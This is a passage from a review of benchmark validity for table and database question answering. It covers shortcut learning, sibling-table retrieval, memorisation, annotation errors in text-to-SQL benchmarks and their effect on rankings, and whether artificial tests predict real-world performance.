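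Transposing a table turns its rows into columns. On transposed tables, OmniTab, a model trained specifically for table questions, fell from 82.2% to 24.4%, while GPT-3.5 fell from 71.8% to 54.5%. OmniTab still lost 42 points after extra training on transposed tables.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether models rely on cell content. They took questions that require a comparison or calculation and removed either the cells needed for the answer or the whole table. The figures are percentages of correct answers on WikiTableQuestions.

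| System | Full table | Needed cells removed | Whole table removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniTab | 58.1 | 12.6 | 7.8 |
| TaPas | 47.0 | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.1 | 16.5 | 7.0 |

GPT-3.5's score without the table was a sixth of its normal score, so most of its right answers depended on the table. TaPas answers by selecting cells and an operation to perform on them, so it had the fewest other ways to answer without the table. All three systems scored higher with some cells missing than with no table, perhaps because the remaining cells helped them guess.

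On the financial questions in FREB-TQA, OmniTab and a similar model, TAPEX, still got 5% to 6% right when the needed cells were missing. The answer to every question they got right was "2019". The models had apparently learned in training that this was a common answer.

A model can also take a shortcut with sorted tables by picking the last row, which often has the smallest value. When Zhou and colleagues moved the relevant rows, TaPas's answers switched between right and wrong for 11.0% of questions with words like "least", but for only 4.0% of other questions. GPT-3.5's answers switched for about 16.5% of each kind, which suggests general instability rather than a shortcut for sorted tables.

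For numerical reasoning, annotators first cut each table down to the cells that the calculation needed. They then changed one or two values in a way that changed the answer, and separately in a way that didn't. In the mountain table, raising K2's height to 8,911 changes which mountain is highest, while lowering Kangchenjunga's from 8,586 to 8,516 doesn't. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect as

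variation = (answers that went from right to wrong + answers that went from wrong to right) / all questions

On WikiTableQuestions, GPT-3.5's variation was 23.2% when the right answer changed and 8.8% when it didn't. For Binder, which has GPT-3.5 write a query and then runs it on the table, the figures were 14.6% and 8.0%. Binder's smaller gap makes sense, because a program that compares heights uses whatever numbers are in the table. But the measure combines gains and losses, so it doesn't show how many of GPT-3.5's original answers came from a shortcut.

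### Nearly identical tables without the evidence

*Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a contrast set to search. Its benchmark, TCR-Bench, has 209 questions and 637 tables, built from the databases in Spider and BIRD. Only one table can answer each question, but the collection also contains "sibling" tables that look very similar but lack the evidence. For "when was everest first climbed", a sibling might be the mountain table without the Everest row.

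To make the sibling tables, the researchers removed a necessary column, deleted 30% to 70% of the rows, or drew a new set of rows. They then used a program to check that no other table in the collection could answer the question. They also reworded questions and column names and reformatted dates and numbers, so that matching exact words would help less.

Some retrievers turn each question and table into a list of numbers. The best of these ranked a table from the right group first for 67.0% of questions, but ranked the right table first for only 18.2%. So when it found the right group, it chose the right table about 27% of the time. A random choice within the group would be right 22% of the time, or 30% if sibling tables with missing columns are excluded.

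Scrambling the values within each column made surprisingly little difference to retrieval. In the mountain table, this might put 1955 beside Everest and 1953 beside K2, leaving the same words and numbers in the table but making its answers wrong. In a test on a subset of the questions, one retriever ranked the intended table first for 37.1% of them before scrambling and 31.4% after. Its rankings seem to depend much more on what a table contains than on which values belong together.

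These mistakes affected the final answers. Qwen3-30B, which wrote them, had an F1 score of 0.755 when given the right table and 0.330 when given the best retriever's top five tables. The right table was among those five for about two thirds of the questions, so the siblings also seem to have caused errors in the model's answers. A second program that read the question together with each of the top ten tables was much better at choosing between them and ranked the right one first for 57.4% of questions.

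The sibling tables in TCR-Bench are artificial, so Tian and colleagues also tested 77 questions on 217 tables from a company's own data, where similar tables occurred naturally. One retriever found the right group of tables for 94.8% of questions but the right table for only 14.3%. Other researchers can't repeat this test because the company's data is private, but the result suggests the problem doesn't come only from how TCR-Bench was made.

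Training on TCR-Bench, which was designed to expose shortcuts, raised one small retriever's success rate there to 49.3%, but its success rate on the company's tables was only 6.5%. It may have learned a new shortcut, recognising traces of the deletion and resampling instead of checking whether a table contains the evidence.

### Do current models still depend on layout?

Newer models also do worse on shuffled tables. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both lost accuracy on them in *MMTU* (2025), a benchmark of 25 kinds of table task. Shuffling columns did more harm than shuffling rows, even though the three leftmost columns stayed in place. Switching the table format between Markdown, CSV and JSON had less effect.

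The effect can be large for small open models. In *The Power of Order*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) shuffled tables from WikiTableQuestions that averaged only ten rows and five columns. Qwen2.5-14B's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.47 to 0.33, and to 0.26 with the most harmful order they found. They had removed 3% of the questions because the answers depended on order, while Zhou and colleagues had removed about 10%, so some order-dependent questions may remain and exaggerate the effect.

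*An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (Dutta, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 506 damaged versions of WikiTableQuestions tables. The damage included columns shifted down a row and digits replaced by letters, but a careful person could still work out the original answer. When the models were given the table as text and could run code, GPT-5.4's score fell from 84.0% to 65.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 87.6% to 78.9%. Warning the models about possible damage raised these scores to 74.1% and 84.5%, so part of the drop came from not checking the tables for damage.

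### Answering from memory

*Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) describes earlier work that found language models had strongly memorised Iris and Wine, two small public datasets that students often use to learn statistics. A model can also guess a missing cell without having memorised it, because the rest of the column makes it predictable. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) therefore compares language models with simple programs on the same cells, to see whether the models do better than they could from the pattern alone.

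The available tests that withhold the table suggest that models can't get most of their right answers from memory. On TCR-Bench, Qwen3-30B's F1 score fell from 0.755 to 0.014 without a table. *Uncovering Limitations of Large Language Models in Information Seeking from Tables* (2024) removed the Wikipedia tables from 500 multiple-choice questions, and models' scores fell to near chance. But these models were much weaker than today's best, which may remember more.

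The chance score can also be hard to define. *TableSeek* (2026) omits the no-table test for statements that a model must label true or false, because models may tend to answer "false" when they have no evidence. Their score would then depend mainly on how many of the statements were false.

Changing the facts in a table can show that a model answers partly from memory, even if it also reads the table. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) copied a football database and changed the countries' capitals, the clubs' stadiums and the players' birth dates. They wrote 214 pairs of matching questions for the two databases and told the models to use only the tables. The scores below are percentages.

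| Type of question | GPT-5.4-Mini, real data | GPT-5.4-Mini, altered data | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, real data | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading one row | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Following links between tables | 94.9 | 84.8 | 94.9 | 88.6 |
| Ordering, counting or comparing across tables | 77.0 | 58.1 | 94.6 | 89.2 |

Both models answered simple lookups from the altered tables perfectly, but did worse when they had to combine facts. Wang and Liu read the models' explanations and found that many wrong answers relied on real-world knowledge. They did not test the models without the tables or count how many wrong answers matched the real data, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from memory. Gemini's gap on the hardest questions is only four questions out of 74.

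The models tested were small commercial ones, and the prompt didn't ask them to reason step by step. So the results show that current models can mix remembered facts with evidence from the table, but not how often the strongest models do.

Rewording a question helps show whether a model has memorised its exact text. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that most of six models did worse on exam questions as the wording moved away from the original, and that scores in law and ethics fell by an average of 20 points. *The Mighty ToRR* (2025) presents each table question in 35 formats, so a model that recognises only one of them scores about 3%. But if the question is when people first climbed Everest, a model that already knows the answer can give it in all 35 formats without reading the table.

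### When a test result is misleading

Whether answering from memory is a fault depends on what the question is for. Raina, Liusie and Gales found in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) that systems could use general knowledge to do much better than chance on language exams without the passage. This is a problem if the exam is meant to measure reading. It is also a problem to answer from memory when a company's database is supposed to be the authority. But someone who only wants to know when people first climbed Everest would be happy with a remembered answer.

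The tests with damaged tables and altered football data reward opposite behaviour. Dutta and colleagues want a model to notice that a value is implausible and correct it, while Wang and Liu want it to accept the table's values. A model that sees a height of 8,911 for K2 could reasonably treat it as a mistake. Test designers have to state in the instructions whether the table is authoritative, or a model can lose marks for good judgement.

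Some changes also produce test items unlike anything a system will encounter in use. Kaushik and Lipton wanted to withhold SQuAD's passages, but the system had to select its answer from a text, so they scattered possible answers among random words. A low score could be partly due to this unusual text. Naturally occurring cases, like the company tables in Tian and colleagues' study, help show whether a weakness matters outside the test.

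Passing a test is also limited evidence that a benchmark is free of shortcuts. A classifier may score at chance because it is too simple to find the clues, and a stronger one might succeed. Each test also looks for a particular kind of artifact, so a benchmark can pass one test and still contain other artifacts, as SQuAD does when the passage is removed. Similarly, shuffling rows would not reveal the "2019" habit.

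### Keeping the questions that defeat a model

In adversarial collection, writers test their questions on a model and keep the ones it gets wrong. DROP's writers did this with an older AI system. If a system always picks the top row of a table of mountains sorted from highest to lowest, it gets "Which mountain is the highest?" right, so a writer would drop that question and might keep "Which mountain is the lowest?" This filtering prevents a benchmark from filling up with questions that a known shortcut can answer.

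Keeping only questions that defeat a shortcut can create a new artifact. If the shortcut is to pick an answer from a table's top row, the remaining questions never have their answer there, and a system can learn to avoid that row. Gururangan and colleagues describe the same problem with filtering: removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a clue that a sentence isn't a contradiction. They suggest balancing such words across the categories instead, or warning writers during collection when they overuse a pattern. *HypoNLI* (2020) points out that filtering and repeated rounds of annotation also make a dataset slower and more expensive to build.

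Selecting questions because one model gets them wrong ties the test to that model's weaknesses. Suppose models A and B each get 70 of 100 draft questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the writers keep only the 30 questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores about 70%, although they were equally good on the drafts. Later models that resemble A will also look worse than they should. Using several different models during collection reduces this bias. Keeping some of the questions they got right allows researchers to measure the effect of the selection.

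Adversarial collection also concentrates mistakes in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong for 50 of 1,000 draft questions, and a model gets 190 of the other 950 wrong. The model will usually be marked wrong on those 50 too. If the writers keep all 240 questions marked wrong without checking them, the share with a wrong key rises from 5% to 21%.

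## Which way of building gives the more reliable answer key?

When a benchmark starts from a database query, the database computes the answer, so the answer always fits the query. The English question may not. Suppose a program picks this query for the mountain table:

```
SELECT Mountain
FROM mountains
WHERE First_ascent < 1955
```

Suppose a query for mountains first climbed before 1955 returns Everest and K2, and someone words the question as "Which mountains had people climbed by 1955?" Most readers would take "by 1955" to include that year, so they would also expect Kangchenjunga, which was first climbed in 1955. The answer key is therefore wrong for the question, even though it matches the query.

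When a benchmark starts from a question, the wording is genuine, but an annotator has to decide what the asker meant and then find the answer. For the question "which mountains are in nepal", an annotator who hasn't looked closely at the table might write the condition `Country = 'Nepal'`, which returns nothing because the cells read "Nepal, China" and "Nepal, India". An annotator who has looked still has to decide whether a mountain on the border counts. If it does, the answer is Everest and Kangchenjunga; otherwise, the table has no answer.

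In text-to-SQL, both approaches produce an English question paired with a query, and the database computes the answer. Most errors are mismatches between the question and the query. Running the query won't reveal them, so someone has to compare the question, the query and the data.

### What the audits found

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, checked 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD's development set. They also checked 121 of the 547 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow, which uses databases on the commercial platform Snowflake. The benchmark's makers had published reference queries for only those 121.

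An AI agent based on OpenAI's o3 first examined each item, running its own queries on the database and reporting any problems. Two researchers then independently checked everything it flagged, and the whole team discussed the cases where the two disagreed. Finally, the researchers looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also included errors from an earlier audit.

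They found faults in 263 of the BIRD items (52.8%) and 76 of the Spider 2.0-Snow items (62.8%). The table shows how many of all the checked items had each kind of fault. Some had more than one.

| Fault | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't do what the question asks | A range includes its end points when the question excludes them | 15% | 31% |
| The query misreads the data or schema | A question about schools also brings in school districts | 31% | 36% |
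| The annotator had a fact wrong | "K-12" treated as grades 1 to 12, although it includes kindergarten | 6% | 7% |
| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could come from either of two tables | 16% | 15% |

The error about schools began in the database description, where annotators had labelled the column that separates schools from districts "unuseful". In seven Spider 2.0-Snow questions, a system got no credit unless it removed quotation marks from its output, but the questions didn't mention this.

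Audits find high rates of faulty items, and the rates depend on what the auditors count as a fault. For *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students checked 200 random questions from BIRD's development set, and two professors settled disagreements. They found 68 faulty items, or 34%. BIRD's team released a revised version in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 were unchanged. Earlier audits of BIRD reported rates from 7% to about 50%.

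Zhou and colleagues also built an automatic detector, which compares each reference query with queries written by four language models. It misses some faults and raises some false alarms, so they corrected its count using hand-checked samples of 200 questions:

estimated fault rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The detector flagged 31.4% of the development questions in the original Spider. On the hand-checked sample, it caught 93% of the faulty items and wrongly flagged 9% of the sound ones. The estimated share of faulty questions is therefore (31.4 − 9) / (93 − 9), or about 27%. The same method gives 37% for the revised BIRD. Both estimates have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

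### Does the order explain the error rates?

The construction orders below come from Dörschner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | What came first | Faulty items | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider 2.0-Snow | Query | 62.8% | Jin and Zhu |
| BIRD Mini-Dev | Question | 52.8% | Jin and Zhu |
| BIRD, revised version | Question | About 37% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Spider | Both together | About 27% | Zhou and colleagues |

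Jin and Zhu made the only direct comparison of query-first and question-first benchmarks, and they found more errors in the query-first one, Spider 2.0-Snow, than in BIRD. But the 10-point gap has a margin of error of almost 10 points, and the benchmarks differ in much more than construction order. Spider 2.0-Snow's reference queries average 162 words and symbols, and its databases average 812 columns, so it has far more opportunities for mistakes than BIRD. The error rates from the two audits of BIRD also differ by more than the gap between BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow. These figures don't show that either order causes more errors.

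The kinds of fault are a little more informative. If starting from the query makes it harder to word the question faithfully, mismatches between question and query should be more common in Spider 2.0-Snow. They are about twice as common there as in BIRD, while the other faults occur at fairly similar rates. This fits the prediction, but some of the mismatches are SQL mistakes that an annotator could make whether the question or the query came first. In one, the annotator swapped latitude and longitude, so the query searched for weather records around the wrong place.

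Question-answering datasets built on knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, allow another rough comparison. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) reports a manual check of more than 1,000 items from 16 such datasets. In WebQSP, whose questions came from Google's search suggestions, only 52% of 100 sampled answers were correct. In CWQ, whose makers combined WebQSP's queries into more complex ones and then had people word the questions, 49% of 300 sampled answers were correct. Starting from a query gave no visible advantage here, perhaps because CWQ inherited many of WebQSP's mistakes.

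### Questions with several right answers

Careful checking can't fully fix an answer key for real questions, because many of them have more than one defensible answer. This is true of over half the questions in NQ-open, a version of Natural Questions in which systems have to find the answer without a supplied page. The annotators screened out ambiguous queries before they saw the Wikipedia page, but people often notice that a question is ambiguous only when they see the competing answers. For example, a reader may not notice the ambiguity in "when was everest first climbed" until they find one date for the first ascent and another for the first without bottled oxygen.

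When a question is ambiguous, its answer key may be correct but incomplete. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions have two equally likely readings and the key covers only one. A system that picks a reading at random and always answers it correctly would score 100% on the clear questions and 50% on the ambiguous ones, or 75% overall.

One remedy for ambiguous questions, including database questions, is to accept several answers. For 14,042 NQ-open questions, researchers have listed every plausible answer, each with a rewording of the question that fits only that answer. *NL2SQLBench* (2026), which reports further mistakes in BIRD's key, recommends checking a system's query against several acceptable ones. Starting from a query avoids some of this work because the builder knows the intended meaning, though someone reading the question still may not, as the "by 1955" example shows.

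### What correcting the key does to rankings

To see how much the errors matter, Jin and Zhu took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set and corrected the 48 that had faults. They ran 16 text-to-SQL agents on the original and corrected versions. Twelve agents scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to a tie for first. The previous leader, Contextual-SQL, fell to seventh. GSR improved slightly but dropped from fourth to thirteenth because others improved much more.

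A companion paper by Jin, Choi and colleagues, *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, shows how the errors could favour one agent over another. In SQL, a count includes repeated entries unless the query contains the word DISTINCT. On four of the 100 questions, the annotators had left out a DISTINCT that the question required. The answer key therefore marked CHESS wrong for including it and OpenSearch-SQL right for omitting it. Those four questions alone moved the gap between the two agents by eight points.

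Replacing almost half of only 100 questions would reorder some closely matched agents even if the old questions had been sound. Sampling probably doesn't explain all of the change, though. Before the corrections, the agents' order on these 100 questions was close to their order on the full development set, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.85. The correlation between their orders before and after the corrections was only 0.32, although with 16 agents the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.7. The researchers also revised items for up to three rounds, stopping when they and their o3-based agent agreed, so the new key may favor systems that interpret questions as o3 does.

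Zhou and colleagues estimated the effect on the full development set of 1,534 questions. Correcting one item can change the gap between two systems by at most two questions, if one system gains a point and the other loses one. If 564 faulty items each did this in a random direction, the standard deviation of the change would be

2√564 / 1,534 ≈ 3.1 percentage points

On this basis, one system would have to lead another by about 5.1 points for the lead to be convincing, and the top system didn't lead any of the next 20 by that much. The calculation exaggerates the random part of the uncertainty, because a correction often affects both systems in the same way. But it assumes that the corrections favour neither system on average, which isn't true when one of them shares the annotators' habits.

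### Using scores to find faulty items

Checking every item by hand is slow, but reviewers can start with the items on which weak systems do better than strong ones, because the key to those items may be wrong. Suppose the key for "Which mountains had people climbed by 1955?" leaves out Kangchenjunga, which was first climbed that year. Systems that interpret the question correctly list Kangchenjunga with the others and get no credit, while systems that interpret "by" as "before" leave it out and match the key.

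Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, turned this into a method. They begin with the common practice of summarising a system by its average score. If that average captures everything the answers reveal about the system's ability, the chance that system *i* gets item *j* right must follow what statisticians call the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ))

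Here *θ*ᵢ is the system's ability and *z*ⱼ is the item's difficulty. A more able system is then more likely to answer each item correctly, so no two items should be negatively correlated across systems.

The method uses three signals to look for items that break this pattern: an item's average correlation with all the other items, its correlation with the total score, and how its links to the other items compare with what chance would produce.

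The researchers applied the first signal to nine benchmarks, including ones based on school mathematics, medical exams and Thai exams, and had people with relevant knowledge inspect the 50 most suspicious items in each. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. One Thai question asked how many nouns a passage contained. The right answer was seven, but a scanning error had turned the Thai numeral 7 into a 3, so none of the options was correct. The 84% applies only to items the method flagged, so it is a poor guide to how common errors are in the whole benchmark.

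Revising a benchmark can change how models rank. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, revision moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third from last to second. The main reason may be faulty automatic scoring rather than wrong answers in the key. Truong and colleagues found faults in about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, and roughly 28 of those involved the automatic scoring. In one case, the program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A model that usually writes amounts with two decimal places could lose many points this way without making any arithmetic mistakes.

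The method needs results from many different systems, and the researchers recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. It can flag a sound item that tests an unusual skill. It will miss an error that every system shares with the annotators, because the item looks easy. It will also miss an error when every system gives the correct answer and the key rejects it, because the results don't vary and no correlation can be calculated. This last kind of error may become more common as systems improve.

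### Why errors matter more as systems improve

Let *e* be the share of items with a wrong key, *a* the system's accuracy on the other items, and *m* the share of wrong keys that its answers happen to match. Its score is

score = *a*(1 − *e*) + *me*

If 10% of the keys are wrong, a system that always gives the right answer scores 90%. A system that scores 94% must have matched at least 40% of the wrong keys, since (0.94 − 0.90) / 0.10 = 0.4. It may have made the same mistakes as the annotators, learned them from similar training data, or seen the key itself.

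The leading systems on BIRD score above 80%. If 37% of the keys were wrong, a perfect system would score 63%, and one that scored 80% would have to match at least 46% of the wrong keys. This is a rough guide, because the official scores come from a hidden test set whose error rate outsiders don't know. Some of the matches would also be harmless, because a faulty query can return the right output by luck. Jin and Zhu had to change the data for six of their 100 questions so that wrong queries would give wrong results. The key to an ambiguous question may also be the answer most people would give.

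But systems trained on BIRD may have learned some of the annotators' mistakes too. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) reports faults in 61.1% of the BIRD training items that experts checked, including wrong SQL in 52.1%.

As a system makes fewer real mistakes, wrong keys also account for a larger share of its apparent mistakes. The table assumes that 10% of keys are wrong and that the system never gives the same wrong answer as the key.

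| Accuracy on items with a correct key | Score | Apparent failures caused by the key |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54.0% | 22% |
| 80% | 72.0% | 36% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 69% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 92% |

A developer who reads through the failures of a system with 60% accuracy will mostly find the system's own mistakes, but at 99% accuracy almost all the failures come from errors in the benchmark. If a system with 95% accuracy matched 40% of the wrong keys, it would score 89.5% and rank above a system with 99% accuracy, even though it makes five times as many mistakes on the sound items.

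Errors in the key can also hide real weaknesses, because developers may assume that the last few failures all come from errors in the benchmark. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguity. The leading models of the time still got some of the remaining questions wrong, including primary school mathematics problems.

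## What can a score on artificial questions say about real use?

A benchmark with a perfect answer key can still be a poor guide to how well a system will serve its users. Generated questions tend to state every condition and nearly always have an answer, while real users leave out details and ask for data that isn't available. Artificial questions are still worth using alongside real ones, because they serve some purposes that real questions can't, and a test can be informative about real use without resembling it.

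### The case for artificial questions

A low score on artificial questions is good evidence that a system will also have problems in real use, unless the stilted wording or the scoring caused the failures. A system that often fails on explicit questions like "Which mountains have a height over 8,500 and a first ascent before 1955?" is unlikely to do better when a user asks for the same mountains in vaguer words. A high score is much weaker evidence that the system will succeed with real users.

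Information-seeking and probing questions also serve different purposes. Rogers and colleagues observe that companies tend to work with information-seeking questions, because progress on them leads directly to better products. Researchers who write probing questions usually want to know whether a machine understands a particular text or picture. A person who had the text would read it rather than ask about it, so such questions are almost inevitably artificial.

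Real questions are also a poor source of rare cases. People don't expect search engines to handle complex questions, so they seldom type them in, and query logs contain too few to test whether a system can answer them. Suppose one request in 1,000 to a hospital database requires noticing that two tables record doses in different units. A random sample of 500 requests would contain no such case about 61% of the time, since 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. A builder who wants to test for this dangerous mistake has to write the questions deliberately.

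Artificial questions also make it easier to find out why a system fails. Two real questions usually differ in topic, length and wording, but a program can change one thing at a time. *What Does My QA Model Know?* (2019) describes multiple-choice questions that a program made from a dictionary and from WordNet, a database of English word meanings and the relations between them. Some test whether a model knows that one thing is a kind of another. The program also takes wrong options from WordNet, so researchers can examine how mistakes depend on the relation between the right and wrong answers.

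There is also no single natural set of questions that every benchmark should copy. Rogers and colleagues note that Google queries don't represent all the questions a person asks in a day. A real question can also become artificial when someone reuses it. The annotators for TopiOCQA, a dataset of conversations, started from queries in Natural Questions but didn't need the answers. Similarly, Google queries aren't necessarily realistic questions to ask of an accountant's database.

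### The case for asking prospective users

In *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) argue that research on systems people instruct in ordinary language should aim for ecological validity, the degree to which findings hold in naturally occurring situations. They propose that researchers start with a group of people who would benefit from such a system and record them using a simulated version, in which a person does the machine's work, such as writing SQL. The researchers would then train a model on these conversations and have people from the same group judge it.

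Benchmarks depart from this ideal in several ways. Some use synthetic language or invented tasks, and others give people scripts that influence their wording. Many collect questions from people who would never use the system. For Spider, 11 computer science students who knew SQL wrote 20 to 50 questions for each database. They were told to cover certain SQL patterns and had no need for the answers.

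Questions written for a benchmark can differ from those people ask when they need an answer. VQA, a large dataset of questions about photographs, was built partly with blind users in mind, but its questions came from sighted crowd workers who were asked to stump an imaginary smart robot. A later project, VizWiz, collected photographs and questions from blind people. Their questions almost always started with "what" and were sometimes incomplete. About 21% required reading text in the picture, and many could not be answered because the photograph was blurred or showed the wrong thing.

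Models of the time did poorly on VizWiz, especially when they had to read text. Both the photographs and the questions had changed, so this doesn't isolate the effect of who asked. But the result shows that a benchmark inspired by one group of users can largely fail to test a skill they need.

Real users also ask follow-up questions. De Vries and colleagues cite a small study of conversations about a database in which 36% of the questions depended on what came before. In another study, a customer asked a simulated sales assistant for the largest disk under $40,000 and then asked, "The largest under $50 000?" Even Natural Questions, whose queries are real, treats each question separately.

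De Vries and colleagues accept that artificial tasks can be useful for trying out new ideas, but they object to using them for small improvements, which may never reach a real application. This distinction seems sensible, because a method that doubles a score has probably solved some real problem, while a one-point gain could come from a method happening to suit the way the questions were made.

As a compromise, they also suggest training on cheap artificial data but testing on a smaller set of realistic questions. The test set can be fairly small. If one system satisfies 80% of requests and another 75%, the gap exceeds the margin of error after about 530 requests to each, or fewer if both answer the same requests. Dörschner and colleagues collected 887 questions from 80 students, so collecting enough is feasible, although someone still has to work out the answers.

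### Do artificial tests rank methods correctly?

The best evidence for artificial questions comes from *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021). Liu, Lee and colleagues compared how 32 benchmarks ranked 20 question-answering methods published between 2016 and 2020. They trained and tested each method separately on each benchmark, then used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the rankings agreed.

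SQuAD and Natural Questions ranked the methods similarly (τ = 0.84), although SQuAD's question writers saw the passage and the Google users whose searches became Natural Questions didn't. Some benchmarks generated by programs agreed with SQuAD just as well, including two versions of the missing-word Children's Book Test (τ = 0.85 and 0.88).

Liu and colleagues then built artificial benchmarks to find out what this agreement depends on. In one, the passages were random words, and each question was a garbled copy of the words around the answer. It ranked older methods much as SQuAD did, but it ranked methods that started from a pretrained language model, such as BERT, differently.

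Another benchmark used facts from Wikidata, a public database. A passage might include "Mae C. Jemison award received Rachel Carson Award", and the question would be "Rachel Carson Award honor received by", followed by a blank. People don't phrase questions this way, but older and newer methods ranked much the same on this benchmark as on SQuAD. The benchmark's questions often used different names from the passage for the same person or relation. When the researchers removed these alternative names, all the methods scored almost perfectly, so the test could no longer separate them. The rankings were similar because the questions required some of the same skills as SQuAD, such as recognising two expressions for one thing.

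SQuAD can be a fair test of systems that answer from a given passage, even if it misleads when used to compare search methods. Liu and colleagues gave every system the passage, but words shared by the question and the passage help most when a system has to find the passage itself. This can explain why their results differ from those of the search experiment by Lee, Chang and Toutanova, in which SQuAD and Natural Questions favoured opposite methods.

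The agreement is also weak evidence about how finished systems will perform. A system trained only on SQuAD can do badly on other benchmarks, even if the method that produced it works well when retrained on each one. And the 20 methods scored from about 65% to 89% on SQuAD, a range so wide that many reasonable tests would detect the differences. Choosing between two current models that are a point or two apart is much harder.

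*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared how 35 models trained to follow instructions ranked on synthetic long-document tests, such as finding a needle in a haystack, and on more realistic tasks, such as summarising legal documents and answering questions about novels. None of the synthetic tests had an average Spearman rank correlation above 0.8 with the realistic tasks.

The original needle test did badly because most models found either nearly all the needles or almost none. The table shows scores on texts of 128,000 tokens.

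| Model | Finding the needle | Answering from search results | Ranking search results | Answering with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |

Three of these models had perfect needle scores but differed widely in how well they ranked search results and cited sources. Gemini 1.5 Pro had by far the lowest needle score but was the best at ranking.

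Scores on harder synthetic tests, with misleading needles near the right one, tracked scores on the realistic tasks more closely. Scores on tests in which a model answers from search results tracked them more closely still. One of these tests used HotpotQA, and its scores had an almost linear relationship with scores on questions about novels. HotpotQA's questions are artificial, and many allow shortcuts, but Yen and colleagues surrounded the evidence with passages that a search program had found for the same question, much as a working system would. Realistic evidence may matter more than realistic questions for predicting performance on long documents.

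A correlation of 0.8 isn't necessarily a failure. With 35 models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9. The realistic tasks also often ranked the models differently, so no single test could have predicted the results on all of them. Those tasks were benchmarks too, so these results don't show how well any of the tests would predict users' success.

### Exam questions and patient records

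*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) compared MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from American medical licensing exams, with records of doctors' actual work. The researchers matched each question to ten patients at a large medical centre whose doctors had made a decision that relied on the same knowledge. They found these patients by searching doctors' notes for treatment plans that contained the drug or diagnosis that answered the exam question.

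Each model answered both the exam questions and the patient cases. The last column shows its accuracy on only those cases whose matching exam question it had answered correctly.

| Model | Exam questions | Patient cases | Cases matched to correct exam answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
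| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between exam and patient accuracy as modest, but there is practically none in these figures. Of the 21 pairs of models, 9 rank the same way on both tests, 11 rank the opposite way and one is tied on the patient cases, so τ is about −0.1. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, but excluding it raises τ only to 0. Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but anyone choosing among them by exam score would not have picked Llama 3, the most accurate on the patient cases.

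The exam results weren't useless, though. If accuracy on patient cases is an average over all the matched cases, one can work out how a model did on the cases whose exam question it had got wrong. For PMY MedLlama, with *w* for that accuracy,

0.36 = 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × *w*

so *w* is about 0.09. This model was right on 45% of cases when it had answered the exam question correctly and on only about 9% when it hadn't. For GPT-4, the same calculation gives 29% and about 26%. An exam can therefore help show which subjects some models know, even when it ranks the models badly.

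Several differences could explain the lower accuracy on patients. The exam offers a choice of answers, and all the models did worse on it as the number of options increased. Real notes are also full of irrelevant detail that exam descriptions leave out. Finally, the comparison treats the doctor's decision as the right answer, though another drug might sometimes have been reasonable.

Table benchmarks may have a similar problem. A single tidy table differs from a company database with a hundred tables in much the same way that the exam description differs from the patient's notes. Replacing the benchmark's question with one from a real user would leave most of that difference.

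### Can models tell that a question is a test?

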